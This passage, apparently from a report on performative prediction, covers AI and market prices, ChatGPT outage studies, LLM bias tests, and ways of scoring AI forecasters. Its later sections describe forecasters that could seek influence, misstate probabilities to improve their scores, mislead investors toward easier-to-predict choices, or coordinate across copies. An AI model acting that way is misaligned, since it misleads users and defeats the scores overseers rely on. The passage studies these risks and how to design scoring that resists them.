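MacKenzie's account is historical and has no equation for how strongly a model pulls prices towards itself. Kleitsikas, Leonardos and Ventre (2025), in *Performative Market Making*, supply one:

change in price = ε × (r − s) × (time elapsed) + random movement

Here s is the current price, r is the valuation implied by the model that most traders use, and ε (epsilon) is the strength of the pull. If ε is zero, the price moves only at random.

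Suppose the price is $100, the dominant model implies $101, and ε is 0.5 per day. The price should close about 39% of the gap in one day, 63% in two and 92% in five. These percentages are the values of λ in the equation for price forecasts, so the longer the scoring window, the more of the forecast comes true through its own influence. The price does not reverse in this price-adjustment model, because nothing pulls it back to an independent value.

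Kleitsikas and colleagues apply this to market makers, who offer to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one. Standard strategies assume that the price moves independently of what market makers do. A market maker who knows about the pull can do better. If she expects the price to rise from $100 towards $101, she can raise both quotes to buy more and sell less before the rise.

If she trades in large enough volume, or others copy her, her new strategy changes how prices move, which changes the best response again. Kleitsikas and colleagues prove that there is a stable strategy, or fixed point, which is still the best response after its own effect on prices. It generally differs from the strategy that best exploits everyone else's current behaviour.

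In their simulations, market makers who allowed for the pull consistently outperformed standard ones as ε increased, which is unsurprising because the simulated prices did follow the dominant model. The equation would also pull the price towards a valuation that was double the correct one. MacKenzie's example of the mistaken formula suggests that traders in a real options market would soon profit from betting against such a valuation.

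## The Citrini scenario and the ChatGPT outages: AI and market prices since 2023

The Black–Scholes formula moved option prices because many traders relied on it. AI chatbots could similarly move share prices, since many investors now consult the same few systems. But one of the most discussed AI-related price moves of 2026 followed a human-written forecast about AI.

### A memo from 2028

On Sunday, February 22, 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm founded by James van Geelen in 2023, published a post called "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" on Substack. The firm wrote it with Alap Shah as a memo dated June 2028. In the scenario, companies replace office workers with AI and spend the savings on more AI, which leads to more layoffs. US unemployment reaches 10.2%, and the S&P 500 falls 38% from its peak. People who lost well-paid jobs then stop paying their mortgages,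 and software companies default on their loans because customers use AI to build their own software (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*).

The preface, reprinted in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, described the memo as "a scenario, not a prediction". A scenario can still justify a price move if it persuades investors that a bad outcome is slightly more likely. In extracts posted under the same title on the forum LessWrong, the S&P 500 nears 8,000 in October 2026 before it crashes. A 38% fall from 8,000 would leave it at about 4,960, or 28% below its actual close on Friday, February 20. If investors raised the probability they gave this outcome by 3.7 percentage points and changed nothing else, the index should have dropped about 1%.

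It did drop 1.0% on the Monday, but investors had other reasons to sell.

### What else happened on February 23

The table uses closing prices from Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026) and the causes that market reports gave that day.

| Company | Change | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | −13.1% | Anthropic's news that its AI could modernise COBOL, an old programming language used mainly on IBM computers |
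| Datadog (software) | −11.3% | General fear of AI competition |
| KKR (private equity) | −8.9% | Its stakes in software companies, and another fund manager's limits on withdrawals |
| Capital One (credit cards) | −8.8% | Citrini's memo |
| American Express | −7.2% | Citrini's memo |
| Williams-Sonoma (home goods) | −6.0% | Tariffs |

The case that the memo caused the falls is strongest for the payment companies. Barchart's *Stocks Finish Sharply Lower on Trade Uncertainty and AI Disruption Fears* linked their falls to Citrini. Briefing.com didn't mention Citrini, but attributed the falls to fears that AI would reduce spending by high earners, which is the memo's argument. Even if American Express usually moves 1.5% for every 1% move in the market, the market's fall would explain only about 1.6 percentage points of its 7.2% drop. The Edge Singapore also blamed the memo for the falls in payment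 and delivery shares, but blamed Anthropic's announcement for IBM's worst day since October 2000.

Tariffs make the fall in the whole index harder to explain. President Trump had announced a temporary 10% tariff on Friday, after a Supreme Court ruling, and raised it to 15% on Saturday, according to CommBank's *US stocks drop as investors weigh AI, tariff impact* (2026). On Monday morning he threatened further tariffs on countries that tried to reopen their trade deals.

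The timing doesn't clearly favour either the 15% tariff or the memo as the cause. Investors could read about both before trading began, yet S&P 500 futures were down only 0.22% early on Monday (Edwards, 2026, *Stocks sell off as traders wake up to the realization that Trump*). The index then opened almost unchanged and briefly rose before software shares started to fall, followed by financial ones (Sosnick, 2026, *Mr. Market's Malign Mood*). According to FXStreet's *The Citrini report* (2026), the memo had already gone viral when people suddenly began to blame it for the selling. The memo may have taken a few hours to reach enough sellers, or traders may have used a familiar story to explain a fall with other causes. In the United Airlines case, by contrast, the price collapsed as soon as the old article reached Bloomberg terminals.

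Investors had also been selling shares for weeks over fears about AI. On February 12, ten days before the memo, the S&P 500 fell 1.6% as investors sold shares in companies that AI might harm, according to *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again as Wall Street searches for next* (Choe, 2026). On February 17, Frank Flight, a strategist at the trading firm Citadel Securities, wrote in *Infl-AI-tion Risks* (2026) that such fears were dominating markets. A 1% fall the following Monday therefore wasn't unusual.

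TheStreet Pro's *Global Intelligence Crisis Takes the Market Down* nonetheless called the memo the primary reason for Monday's losses. Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested more cautiously that this may have been the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". That claim fits the evidence better. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman compared the reaction to the panic over Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion. But many of Welles's listeners mistook the play for news, while Citrini's readers could see that the memo was set in 2028.

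### Citadel Securities' reply

Flight answered the memo on February 24 in *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Flight, 2026). He pointed out that job advertisements for software engineers had risen 11% in a year. He also cited survey data showing that daily use of AI at work was stable, and argued that new technologies usually spread slowly at first and level off later. Replacing office workers on the memo's scale would take far more computing power, which would raise the price of computing until some human workers were cheaper.

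He objected mainly to the memo's scenario of collapsing demand. If AI lets companies produce more at lower cost, prices fall and people can buy more with the same income. The owners of AI also spend or invest their profits. For demand to collapse, wages would have to collapse and the owners would have to leave their profits idle.

That is a strong argument against the memo's mechanism, but figures from early 2026 can't show what will happen by 2028. The technology analyst Paul Kedrosky suggested a milder version of the scenario, based on late eighteenth- and early nineteenth-century Britain, when output per person grew but wages stagnated. A company that depends on employees' spending could suffer in such a period even if the economy as a whole grew. Flight's reply also doesn't show that the market overreacted, because a 3.7-percentage-point rise in the chance of a crash would justify the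 whole fall in the index.

The later level of the S&P 500 is a poor test of whether investors panicked. Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *People are getting fake news on their phones* that on the Tuesday the index was less than 2% below its level a month earlier. But in the memo, the first layoffs raise profits and the index climbs until October 2026, to 17% above that Monday's close, so a recovery during 2026 would fit the memo and a brief panic equally well. A quick rebound in payment companies' shares relative to the market would be better evidence of a reversal.

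The episode shows how sensitive prices had become to forecasts about AI. Because people wrote the memo, it provides no evidence about the influence of forecasts made by AI.

### What changes when ChatGPT goes down

*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) reports that in surveys from 2023 and 2024, more than 40% of individual investors said they used generative AI for investment decisions. In 2024, the consultancy Deloitte projected that the share would reach 78% by 2028. OpenAI's ChatGPT received 77% of the traffic to the 60 largest generative AI tools in April 2025.

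ChatGPT outages provide a natural experiment because all users lose access at once, usually for reasons unconnected with the stock market. The Lancaster University study used 21 full outages during US trading hours in 2023 and 2024, which lasted about 100 minutes on average. OpenAI's incident reports gave causes for 11 of them, such as software bugs and power failures.

One outage began at 12:41 p.m. on March 20, 2023 and lasted past the close of trading. The study compares each share's trading in the 40 five-minute intervals before the close with the same intervals on the five previous trading days, leaving out March 15, when there was another outage. Across all 21 outages, the differences were:

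| Measure | Change during outages |
|---|---|
| Individual investors' trading volume | −5.6% |
| Volatility specific to one company | −12.1% |
| Volatility shared across an industry | −20.6% |
| Volatility shared across the market | −27.5% |
| Effective gap between buying and selling prices | −4.4% |

Shares also moved together less during outages. A single market-wide pattern accounted for 11.4% of the variation in five-minute returns, against 17.0% on the comparison days. He concludes that ChatGPT gives many people similar answers, so their mistakes no longer cancel out.

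The fall in trading volume is easy to believe, and it disappears when the study, as a check, assigns each outage to the day before. The fall in market-wide volatility is surprisingly large for a change of 5.6% in the trading of individual investors, who are only part of the market. The data contain 1.56 million observations from 2,340 companies, but only 21 outages with which to measure market-wide effects, because all the companies share the same market on any given day. The statistical tests allow for this, but a few unusual weeks could still influence the averages. For example, the March 20 outage, which makes up almost a tenth of the total outage time, is compared with days in the week after Silicon Valley Bank failed, when markets were exceptionally turbulent.

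### Did ChatGPT's users overreact?

He tested for overreaction by looking for price reversals. When ChatGPT was available, prices were lower for about 15 minutes after heavy selling by individual investors, then recovered within three to five days. This pattern weakened during outages, which He takes as evidence that ChatGPT had encouraged people to oversell. But most estimates of how outages changed the pattern were significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard when a study tests many time periods.

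By contrast, the results for buying suggest that ChatGPT may have improved investors' purchases. When ChatGPT was available, heavy buying was followed by small further gains over the next five days, although these were also only weakly significant. During outages, heavy buying was followed by a price fall over three days, and this difference was much more significant.

He focuses on selling because investors can normally sell only what they already own, so they may think more carefully about selling. This is reasonable, but if ChatGPT drew everyone's attention to the same shares, Barber and Odean's work suggests that the overreaction should appear mainly in buying. The evidence of overselling is therefore suggestive at best. The effect of outages on the pattern was weaker for companies with a lot of recent news, perhaps because users with more facts to ask about get more varied answers.

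### The same outages, the opposite conclusion

Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* found that total trading volume fell by about 10% during ChatGPT outages, with a larger drop for professional investors than for individuals. The drop became marked only after about 30 minutes, which suggests that investors used ChatGPT for research before a trade. If they had been using it to place orders, volume should have dropped immediately. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?*, also used outages, to argue that ChatGPT makes prices more informative. They studied eight outages between February and August 2023, so the two studies probably share several events.

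Both studies found that a trade of a given size moved the price less during outages. They explain this differently, and the finding is consistent with either explanation. Cheng and colleagues infer that fewer informed people were trading, because dealers adjust their prices more when they suspect that the other side knows something they don't. The other study found that, during outages, individual investors bought more after price falls and sold more after rises. Such trades make it easier for the market to absorb other people's orders.

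Cheng and colleagues also found that AI-assisted trading made prices more informative in the long run. This doesn't necessarily contradict the evidence of herding. Suppose 100 investors each estimate a share's value with an independent error of about $10. Their average will typically be off by about $1. If they all adopt the estimate of a chatbot that is typically off by $5, each investor becomes more accurate, but their average is now typically off by $5 as well. Better advice can therefore make prices less accurate if everybody gets the same advice. Professional investors who use AI to check facts for themselves could still push prices closer to what shares are worth.

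Access to ChatGPT also seems to have helped some investors diversify, which complicates the case against it. During Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT, the shares in investors' portfolios became more correlated and the portfolios more volatile, according to a study by Even-Tov and colleagues, as summarised by He.

Investors who lose ChatGPT can switch to another chatbot, which would hide part of ChatGPT's effect. *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* by LeCompte describes a study by Lu, Xu and Vulicevic (2026) that could address this problem. They tracked outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from March 2023 to November 2025 and separated those that hit several providers at once. They focused on outages that coincided with company news and lasted past the market's close, then compared daily returns with and without an outage. It would support the explanation from Cheng and colleagues if prices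 absorb news more slowly when several chatbots are down, and the evidence of overreaction if the first reaction is smaller and less of it reverses.

### Why an outage can't measure one forecast

During an outage, investors lose everything ChatGPT does for them, including share tips, summaries of company accounts and definitions of financial terms. The researcher had no access to users' questions, ChatGPT's answers or individual trading accounts. The equation for price forecasts requires a published forecast, F, which an outage doesn't supply. If ChatGPT had told half its users to buy a share and the other half to sell it, an outage would reduce trading even though the advice had no net effect on the price.

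Ecker and colleagues came closer to measuring the effect of AI's opinions, because they analysed questions sent to a large AI provider. According to He's summary, the average tone of the answers about a share was related to its abnormal return on the same day. But a chatbot with access to the morning's news will give more negative answers about a company whose shares have already fallen, so the price could be affecting the answers.

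Researchers can avoid this problem in controlled tests, where they choose what the model sees.

### Do language models follow the crowd?

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) repeated a laboratory experiment on herding, replacing the original 32 finance professionals with four language models: two versions of Claude, one of Meta's Llama models and one from Amazon. Each trader in the experiment gets a private clue about whether an asset has a high or low value, and can see what earlier traders did. A trader herds by ignoring the clue and following the others.

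| | Finance professionals | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions based on the private clue | 46–51% | 61–97% |
| Decisions that ignored the clue because of earlier trades | about 20% | 0–9% |

The ranges cover different versions of the experiment. When the models did ignore their clue, they traded against the crowd. In some situations the trading history contains more information than a single clue, so following others is most profitable, but the models often missed this. When the researchers explained how to maximise profit, the models followed others more often in these situations but remained reluctant.

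The models weren't perfectly logical either. The clues were colours, and the models did well when green meant a high value and red a low one. When the researchers swapped the colours, very few of the models' decisions were rational, even though the instructions explained what each colour meant.

Hansen and Lee take their results as an early sign that AI advice could lead to fewer bubbles. But they tested whether models copy other traders, and explicitly did not study what happens when many people rely on the same model. Each trader in the experiment has a separate clue, whereas two users who ask the same chatbot about the same share may get the same clue. Their orders can then be correlated even if neither the users nor the model responds to other traders' actions.

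### Do they repeat analysts' opinions?

The models in that experiment had a private clue and could see earlier trades, but they read nobody's opinion. In *Fin-Bias*, Hu and Zhao (2026) tested whether models follow a written opinion. They collected 8,868 analyst reports whose first sentence gave a rating of bullish, neutral or bearish, and asked models to read each report and give their own rating. In one version they removed the first sentence, and in another they replaced the rating with a false one.

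OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed with the analyst about 87% of the time without seeing the rating and 95% of the time when it could see it. Much of that agreement is unsurprising because the rest of the report still contained the analyst's arguments. The false ratings are a better test, and GPT-5's answer matched them in 33.5% of cases. It had disagreed with the analyst only about 13% of the time when it saw no rating, so at most that share of its answers would have matched the false rating anyway. The false rating therefore changed its answer in roughly a fifth of cases. Across all the models tested, answers matched the false rating about 38% of the time on average, with a range of 11% to 60% and no clear advantage for larger models.

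Copying the analysts' real ratings didn't make the models better forecasters. Hu and Zhao compared the ratings with later share returns and found that analysts were right 33% of the time, and so were most models that could see their ratings. A forecaster who answered "neutral" every time would have been right for 40% of the shares. Over 72% of the analysts' ratings were bullish, so a model that repeats them will mostly recommend buying.

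These results make it more plausible that chatbots could amplify analysts' influence. An investor who never reads brokers' research may ask a chatbot about a share and get an answer that leans towards the latest upgrade. But each model in the experiment read only one report, whereas a chatbot that searches the web may find several analysts who disagree. Nobody traded on the models' answers, either.

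In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, a working paper from Spain's market regulator, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) tested chatbots' stock picks in live markets. Every month from April 2025 to January 2026, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score the 35 shares in Spain's main index. The chatbots made recurring mistakes, such as using outdated figures, but were able to beat the market when people guided them and corrected their reasoning. The study did not measure whether the picks moved prices.

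None of these studies traces a price move to one published pick by an AI system. Doing so would require the exact time the system published the pick, the number of investors who saw it and, as with analysts' recommendations, a comparison group of similar picks that nobody saw.

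## Scoring AI price forecasters on skill and not on their own price impact

Developers rank AI forecasters by how well their forecasts match later events. If traders follow a price forecast, their orders help it come true, so the score reflects the forecaster's popularity as well as its skill. One proposed safeguard is a myopic forecaster, an AI system trained to maximize only its score on the present forecast. It offers little protection here, because prices react before that forecast is scored.

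### What a myopic forecaster can still do

The proposal comes from research on oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions. Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein explain in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that an oracle that cared about its total score over many questions might give a wrong answer today to steer people towards easier questions tomorrow. A myopic oracle, which cares only about its score on the current question, has no reason to do that, but it can still gain from a self-fulfilling answer. In their example, people trust an oracle so much that they buy shares when it predicts a rise and sell when it predicts a fall, so either forecast would be correct.

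Share prices moved within seconds when CNBC reported an analyst's view, while the Dartboard picks took days or weeks to lose their gains. A forecaster scored at the end of the day therefore benefits from its followers' orders, because any reversal comes after scoring. Rewarding the forecaster for later scores as well wouldn't necessarily help, because it could correctly predict the rise and then the reversal.

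Hudson and Treutlein also considered oracles whose objectives cover only a very short period, in the hope that this would leave no time for manipulation, but they were not optimistic. They add that this myopia can fail if a system takes copies of itself into account. Each copy might accept a slightly worse score on its own forecast if it reasoned that the others would do the same and that all would gain.

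### Seeking influence and merely benefiting from it

A forecaster can benefit from influence without seeking it. Suppose a system always reports its actual estimate and has no information about its followers. Their orders still push prices toward its forecasts and improve its score, so customers will overrate it, but its forecasts are the same as they would be without an audience. A system that seeks influence chooses a forecast partly for its effect on the price, so the forecast may differ from its actual estimate.

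Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists four ways in which influence-seeking could arise even if nobody intends it:

- The system may compare possible forecasts and pick the one with the highest expected score, either by design or because it learned to do so in training.
- Developers or competition between companies may favour the systems with the best scores, whatever produced those scores.
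- A system trained only on past data may start to use its influence once it operates in a world where it knows it has some.
- Developers may build powerful systems with a method other than gradient descent, the usual technique of adjusting a model in small steps to reduce its errors.

Competition can turn a harmless benefit from price impact into influence-seeking. Suppose a company runs 100 versions of a forecaster, keeps the ten with the best live scores and builds the next generation from them. Versions that happen to make bold, persuasive forecasts attract more followers and so score better. After several rounds, the surviving versions will be good at moving prices, even if none ever compared the effects of two forecasts.

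### Calling the direction of a price

A forecaster's influence on prices distorts its score more for some prediction tasks than for others. The simplest task is predicting whether a share will rise or fall.

Suppose a share's daily moves follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 2%. A forecaster with no skill picks shares at random and says they will rise. If nobody traded on these forecasts, half would be right. If publishing a forecast pushes the price up by 1%, the forecast is wrong only when everything else that day lowers the price by more than 1%, or half a standard deviation. That happens 31% of the time, so 69% of the forecasts are right.

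The table extends the example to other scoring windows, assuming the 1% push lasts. A trading day has 6.5 hours, and a month has about 21 trading days.

| Scoring window | Standard deviation of the price move | "Up" calls that are right |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 0.8% | 90% |
| One day | 2.0% | 69% |
| One week | 4.5% | 59% |
| One month | 9.2% | 54% |

A shorter window makes the distortion worse, because other events have less time to move the price. An analyst who had no followers but could identify shares about to gain 1% would get the same results, so the score alone can't distinguish skill from influence.

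### Forecasting the price itself

A forecaster who names a price can be scored on squared error, the square of the gap between forecast and outcome. In the equation P = V + λ(F − V), the forecaster misses by (1 − λ)(F − V). With random noise in the price, the average squared error is

(1 − λ)² × (F − V)² + the variance of the noise

For any λ from 0 up to but not including 1, this score is lowest when F equals V. A forecaster therefore still does best by publishing its honest estimate of V, even if it knows about its followers. But its influence reduces the penalty for being wrong. At λ = 0.8, the penalty is 4% of what it would be without influence, so an error of $10 adds 4 points to the score instead of 100.

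A large following can then make up for a lack of skill. A forecaster with λ at 0.8 who misjudges V by $10 has a squared error against the price of 4, lower than the 9 of a forecaster with no followers who misjudges a similar share by $3.

Influence also makes it harder to rank forecasters who have equally large followings. Suppose one typically misjudges V by $2 and the other by $10, and noise typically moves the price by $5. Their average squared errors are 29 and 125 without influence, but 25.2 and 29 if both have a λ of 0.8. If all the errors follow bell curves and are independent, separating the two forecasters by two standard errors takes about 14 forecasts from each without influence and about 800 with it.

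### Forecasting a probability

Probability forecasts create a stronger incentive to mislead. A proper scoring rule rewards forecasters for stating their true beliefs, provided the forecast can't affect the outcome. The best-known is the Brier, or quadratic, score, which penalises the squared gap between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% receives a penalty of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 70%, the average penalty for this forecast is 0.21, and any other forecast has a higher one.

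Now suppose the forecast affects the outcome. If a forecaster publishes a probability p that a share will close above $100, its followers' orders make the true chance 0.49 + 0.3p. The only fixed point is 0.70, since 0.49 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.70. But a higher forecast scores better:

| Published chance | True chance after publication | Penalty for inaccuracy | Penalty for unpredictability | Total penalty |
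|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| 85% | 74.5% | 0.011 | 0.190 | 0.201 |
| 100% | 79% | 0.044 | 0.166 | 0.210 |

Even an honest forecaster is penalized for unpredictability, and the penalty is largest when the true chance is 50%. Overstating the chance makes the forecast less accurate but pushes the true chance further from 50%, and the forecaster scores best by reporting 85%. This problem didn't arise with squared error, because in that case the forecast changed the price but not the amount of noise.

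Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, gives a formula for the best forecast when a forecast pulls the true chance towards itself. With b as the chance before any pull and a as the strength of the pull, it is

b + a(2b − 1) / (2 − 4a)

as long as a is below 0.5 and the result is between 0 and 1. Here b is 0.7 and a is 0.3, which gives 0.85. If a rises to 0.375, the best forecast is 100%.

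Chan proposes auditing forecasters and fining them for misreporting. In the example, a fine equal to the squared gap between the published and honest forecasts would lower the best report from 85% to about 74%. But an auditor would have to know the honest forecast, and Chan acknowledges it is unclear how to fine an algorithm.

### The limits of scoring rules

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every proper scoring rule that rewards only the true belief, there is a case with exactly one fixed point in which the forecaster scores better by reporting something else. If the outcome depends smoothly on the forecast but in an otherwise fairly arbitrary way, an honest report between 0% and 100% almost never gets the best score.

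They also put an upper limit on the problem. Under the quadratic score with two possible outcomes, the gap between the best report and the resulting chance is at most the strength of the influence times the report's distance from 50%. In the example, that is 0.3 × 0.35, or 10.5 percentage points, which equals the gap between 85% and 74.5%. When they simulated 948 random cases with five outcomes, the average inaccuracy was 0.10, about the same as an error of 7 percentage points on each of two outcomes.

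Inaccuracy isn't the only danger. In another of their examples, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The chance of a run after a published forecast p is

p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

This has three fixed points, at 10%, 60% and 90%. Forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same average penalty of 0.09, so the score gives the AI no reason to prefer the one that spares the bank. An AI that maximised the quadratic score would instead announce that a run was certain, because a forecast of 100% makes the true chance 94.6% and lowers the average penalty to 0.054.

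For events with two outcomes, a specially designed scoring rule can bring the best report as close to a fixed point as desired, but it must penalize errors far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. To keep errors within one percentage point when the influence is 0.3, the rule that Oesterheld and colleagues construct penalizes a small mistake near 67% about 12 times as heavily as one near 50%. If the influence can be as strong as 1, the ratio is about 4,000. An AI trained this way might learn very little about events with probabilities near 50%. If there are several fixed points, the rule also favours the highest or the lowest.

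No such rule exists for three or more outcomes. Some error must remain, and it grows at least in proportion to the forecast's influence on the price. A forecast that gives separate chances of a rise, a fall and little change has three outcomes, so better scoring alone can't ensure an honest forecast.

### Hiding some of the forecasts

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes scoring a forecast only if nobody has read it. Occasionally, a forecast is selected at random and never shown to anyone, and an automatic system scores it once the outcome is known. Users see all the other forecasts, but the AI earns no score for them. The AI therefore does best by predicting what would happen if its forecast stayed hidden. In the equation for price forecasts, the AI is scored against V, which removes both the reward for influence and the unearned part of the score.

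The published forecasts can then be wrong. In their experiment, a small neural network predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies, which ranged from 0 to 25. When the forecast was public, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. The network's errors fell to zero only on sealed forecasts. It learned to predict 6 for a company heading for a profit of 6, and publishing that forecast raised the profit to 7.8. The correct public forecast would have been 10.5.

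Sealing also produces scores slowly. If a company seals one forecast in 20, it needs 2,000 forecasts to score 100. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a version in which the sealing happens only in the AI's model of the world, so users see every forecast. But then there are no real sealed outcomes to check the forecasts against.

Even if the sealing works, a short scoring window can reward a forecaster for withholding what it discovers. Suppose a share trades at $100, and a forecaster discovers news that makes it worth $110, which the company will reveal in three months. If the score depends on next week's price, the forecaster does best by predicting $100.

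The seal must also cover other oracles' answers to the same question. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the question to a second oracle after the first one's answer has been sealed, because the first would then have an incentive to predict the effect of the second answer. Hudson and Treutlein describe a similar problem in which OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle forecasts as if nobody will read its own answer but people will read the other's. The only forecasts stable for both are then fixed points. Many investors ask similar chatbots about the same shares, so hiding one chatbot's answer might change very little.

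Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits an oracle to a short list of safe answers. In one of their examples, the oracle predicts which company's shares will do best over the next week. They acknowledge that this prediction could be self-fulfilling, so a short list doesn't solve the problem.

### Publishing at random

A company could also publish a random half of its forecasts, withhold the rest, and compare the accuracy of the two halves. The withheld half shows how accurate the forecaster is without followers, and the difference between the halves shows how much publication adds. Nobody has made this comparison for stock analysts.

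Schmitt (2026), in *Algometrics*, proves that some such experiment is necessary. He distinguishes the error a model makes when nobody trades on its forecasts from the error it makes when people do. Past data in which nobody traded on the model reveal only the first kind of error, because they are consistent with any strength of influence on the market. Collecting more data of this kind doesn't help.

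He also shows that influence can reverse a ranking. In his example, a bold model predicts all of the next price move that the data justify, and a cautious model predicts only a quarter of it. When nobody trades on the forecasts, the bold model is more accurate. Trading on a forecast in this example shrinks the move by using up the opportunity. If trading is heavy enough that acting on the bold forecast would remove more than 60% of the move, the cautious model has the smaller error. This self-defeating case resembles the way return patterns shrink after they are published.

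The experiment needs fewer calls when publication moves prices more. In the example where publication raises the share of correct calls from 50% to 69%, 100 published and 100 withheld calls would normally be enough to detect the difference. If publication moves prices by only 0.1%, the share rises to 52%, and the experiment needs about 5,000 calls of each kind.

Choosing at random which forecasts to publish measures the whole announcement effect, including the effect of any facts the forecast reveals, so it doesn't isolate the forecast's own price impact. The comparison is also less reliable if a published forecast moves the shares of companies whose forecasts were withheld, as the United Airlines story moved other airlines' shares. And if developers train the AI on its scores from published forecasts, the AI still has a reason to seek influence.

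A company might instead show a forecast to a small share of its users. If it shows the forecast to 1% of them and multiplies the price effect by 100, it will probably overestimate the effect of showing it to everyone. Schmitt notes that price moves tend to grow with the square root of order volume, in which case 100 times the volume would move the price only ten times as far.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, Meng and Chen (2026) try to estimate influence across the whole market. In their model, AI systems make similar mistakes and are retrained on prices that their own earlier forecasts helped to move, so they can appear more competent than they are. Using American investment managers' reported holdings from 2013 to 2024, they calculate that this feedback makes losses in extreme events 18% to 54% larger.

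That estimate depends on the strength of the feedback, which Meng and Chen infer from how slowly prices return to fundamental value, but prices can return slowly for reasons unrelated to AI. Meng and Chen acknowledge that measuring the cause directly would require an outside disruption of AI predictions, such as an outage.

### Starting from a later price

A scorer could start from the price an hour or a day after publication, which the Dartboard contest did not do. In the direction example, this would bring the forecaster with no skill back to 50%.

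But starting the measurement later also removes the credit for any facts that a forecast reveals, so an AI would score better by predicting slow trends than by finding new information.

The contest's longer window also makes skill harder to detect. Suppose a forecaster whose calls nobody follows can identify shares that will gain 1% within a day. With daily scoring, 27 calls are usually enough to show that it beats a coin toss, but monthly scoring takes about 530 because a month of other news obscures the gain. Developers may have replaced the model by the time the results arrive. A longer window also can't remove a forecast's effect on the price when that effect is permanent, as it can be if a company sells new shares at the higher price.

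### Forecasts for each possible response

A conditional forecast gives a separate prediction for each way people might respond to it. For example, a forecaster could say that a share will cost $100 if the forecaster's followers buy nothing and $104 if they buy $10 million of shares. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that a correct conditional forecast always exists if the forecast affects the outcome only through the responses it lists.

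In one of their examples, about Covid-19, officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many cases is above 50%, and distancing always works. Any single forecast will be wrong, but a forecaster can correctly say that there will be many cases without distancing and few with it.

For a share, the scorer would need to know how much the followers bought, which only their brokers may know. Forecasts can also affect prices in ways that aren't on the list. For instance, a lender might refuse to renew a company's loan after reading a gloomy forecast, even if no follower sells a share.

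Conditional forecasts also give the forecaster a new reason to mislead. Suppose an investor will back whichever of two start-ups has the better chance of success, and the first has a 50% chance and the second 25%. If the forecaster is honest, the investor chooses the first, and the forecaster's average quadratic penalty is 0.25. If it claims that the first has only a 20% chance, the investor chooses the second, which is easier to predict, and the penalty falls to 0.19. Nobody discovers the lie, because the investor never backs the first start-up.

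Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't reliably prevent this, even when conditional forecasts remove the direct influence on the outcome. One of their solutions rewards the forecaster mainly for how well the user does, with a small bonus for accuracy. This works if the user can quantify their goals and the options differ by a known minimum amount. An investor's profit is easier to measure than most goals.

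They also suggest estimating the penalty for unpredictability and subtracting it from the score. In the share-price example, a forecast of 70% would then have an average penalty of 0 and a forecast of 85% a penalty of 0.011, so the honest forecast would score better. But estimating the penalty requires several outcomes under the same conditions, and a day in the market never repeats exactly. Even with a good estimate, the score wouldn't measure skill, because a forecaster so influential that every forecast came true would get a perfect score.

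### Forecasters in competition

Hudson has two or more AI forecasters compete on the same questions. Each is scored on its accuracy minus the others' average accuracy, so the scores add up to zero. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the user towards an easy question, because the question is equally easy for its rivals.

Suppose two forecasters assess the start-ups, and the investor believes the more favourable forecast for each. If one forecaster claims the first start-up has a 20% chance and the other honestly says 50%, the investor backs that start-up. The dishonest forecaster's average penalty is 0.34 and the honest one's is 0.25. Each forecaster's score is the other's penalty minus their own, so the dishonest forecaster scores −0.09 and the honest one +0.09. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium of this zero-sum competition, the investor learns the truth about the best option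 and chooses it. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum competition achieves this, so honesty is unlikely to arise by accident.

In a simulation with eight possible actions, models trained only for accuracy learned to steer the user's decisions. They became more accurate about the actions the user took, but less accurate across all actions and less useful to the user. Models trained in competition avoided this, and competition largely removed the behavior from models that had already learned it. The proofs assume that all forecasters have the same information, and Hudson has tested the method only in this simulation.

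The same approach works in the share-price example if the two forecasters have equal influence. Suppose the true chance is 49% plus 0.3 times the average of their forecasts. The penalty for unpredictability is the same for both, so it cancels out. If one forecasts 70%, the other does best to forecast 70% too.

However, competition can work worse than ordinary scoring when forecasters have unequal followings. Suppose a share would cost $100 without the forecasts, one forecaster has a λ of 0.8, and its rival has no followers and forecasts $100. If the popular forecaster predicts $110, the price goes to $108. Its squared error is 4 and its rival's is 64, so it wins by 60. If the popular forecaster instead predicts $150, the price goes to $140 and it wins by 1,500. Under ordinary squared error, its best forecast would have been $100. Hudson's theorem doesn't cover this case because it requires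 forecasts that are conditional on the response.

### Training that ignores influence

Another approach is to change how the AI learns. Ordinary training compares a forecast with the outcome, treats that outcome as given, and moves the next forecast towards it. Treutlein and Hudson show in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that if this process settles, it settles on a fixed point, even though the forecasts are public.

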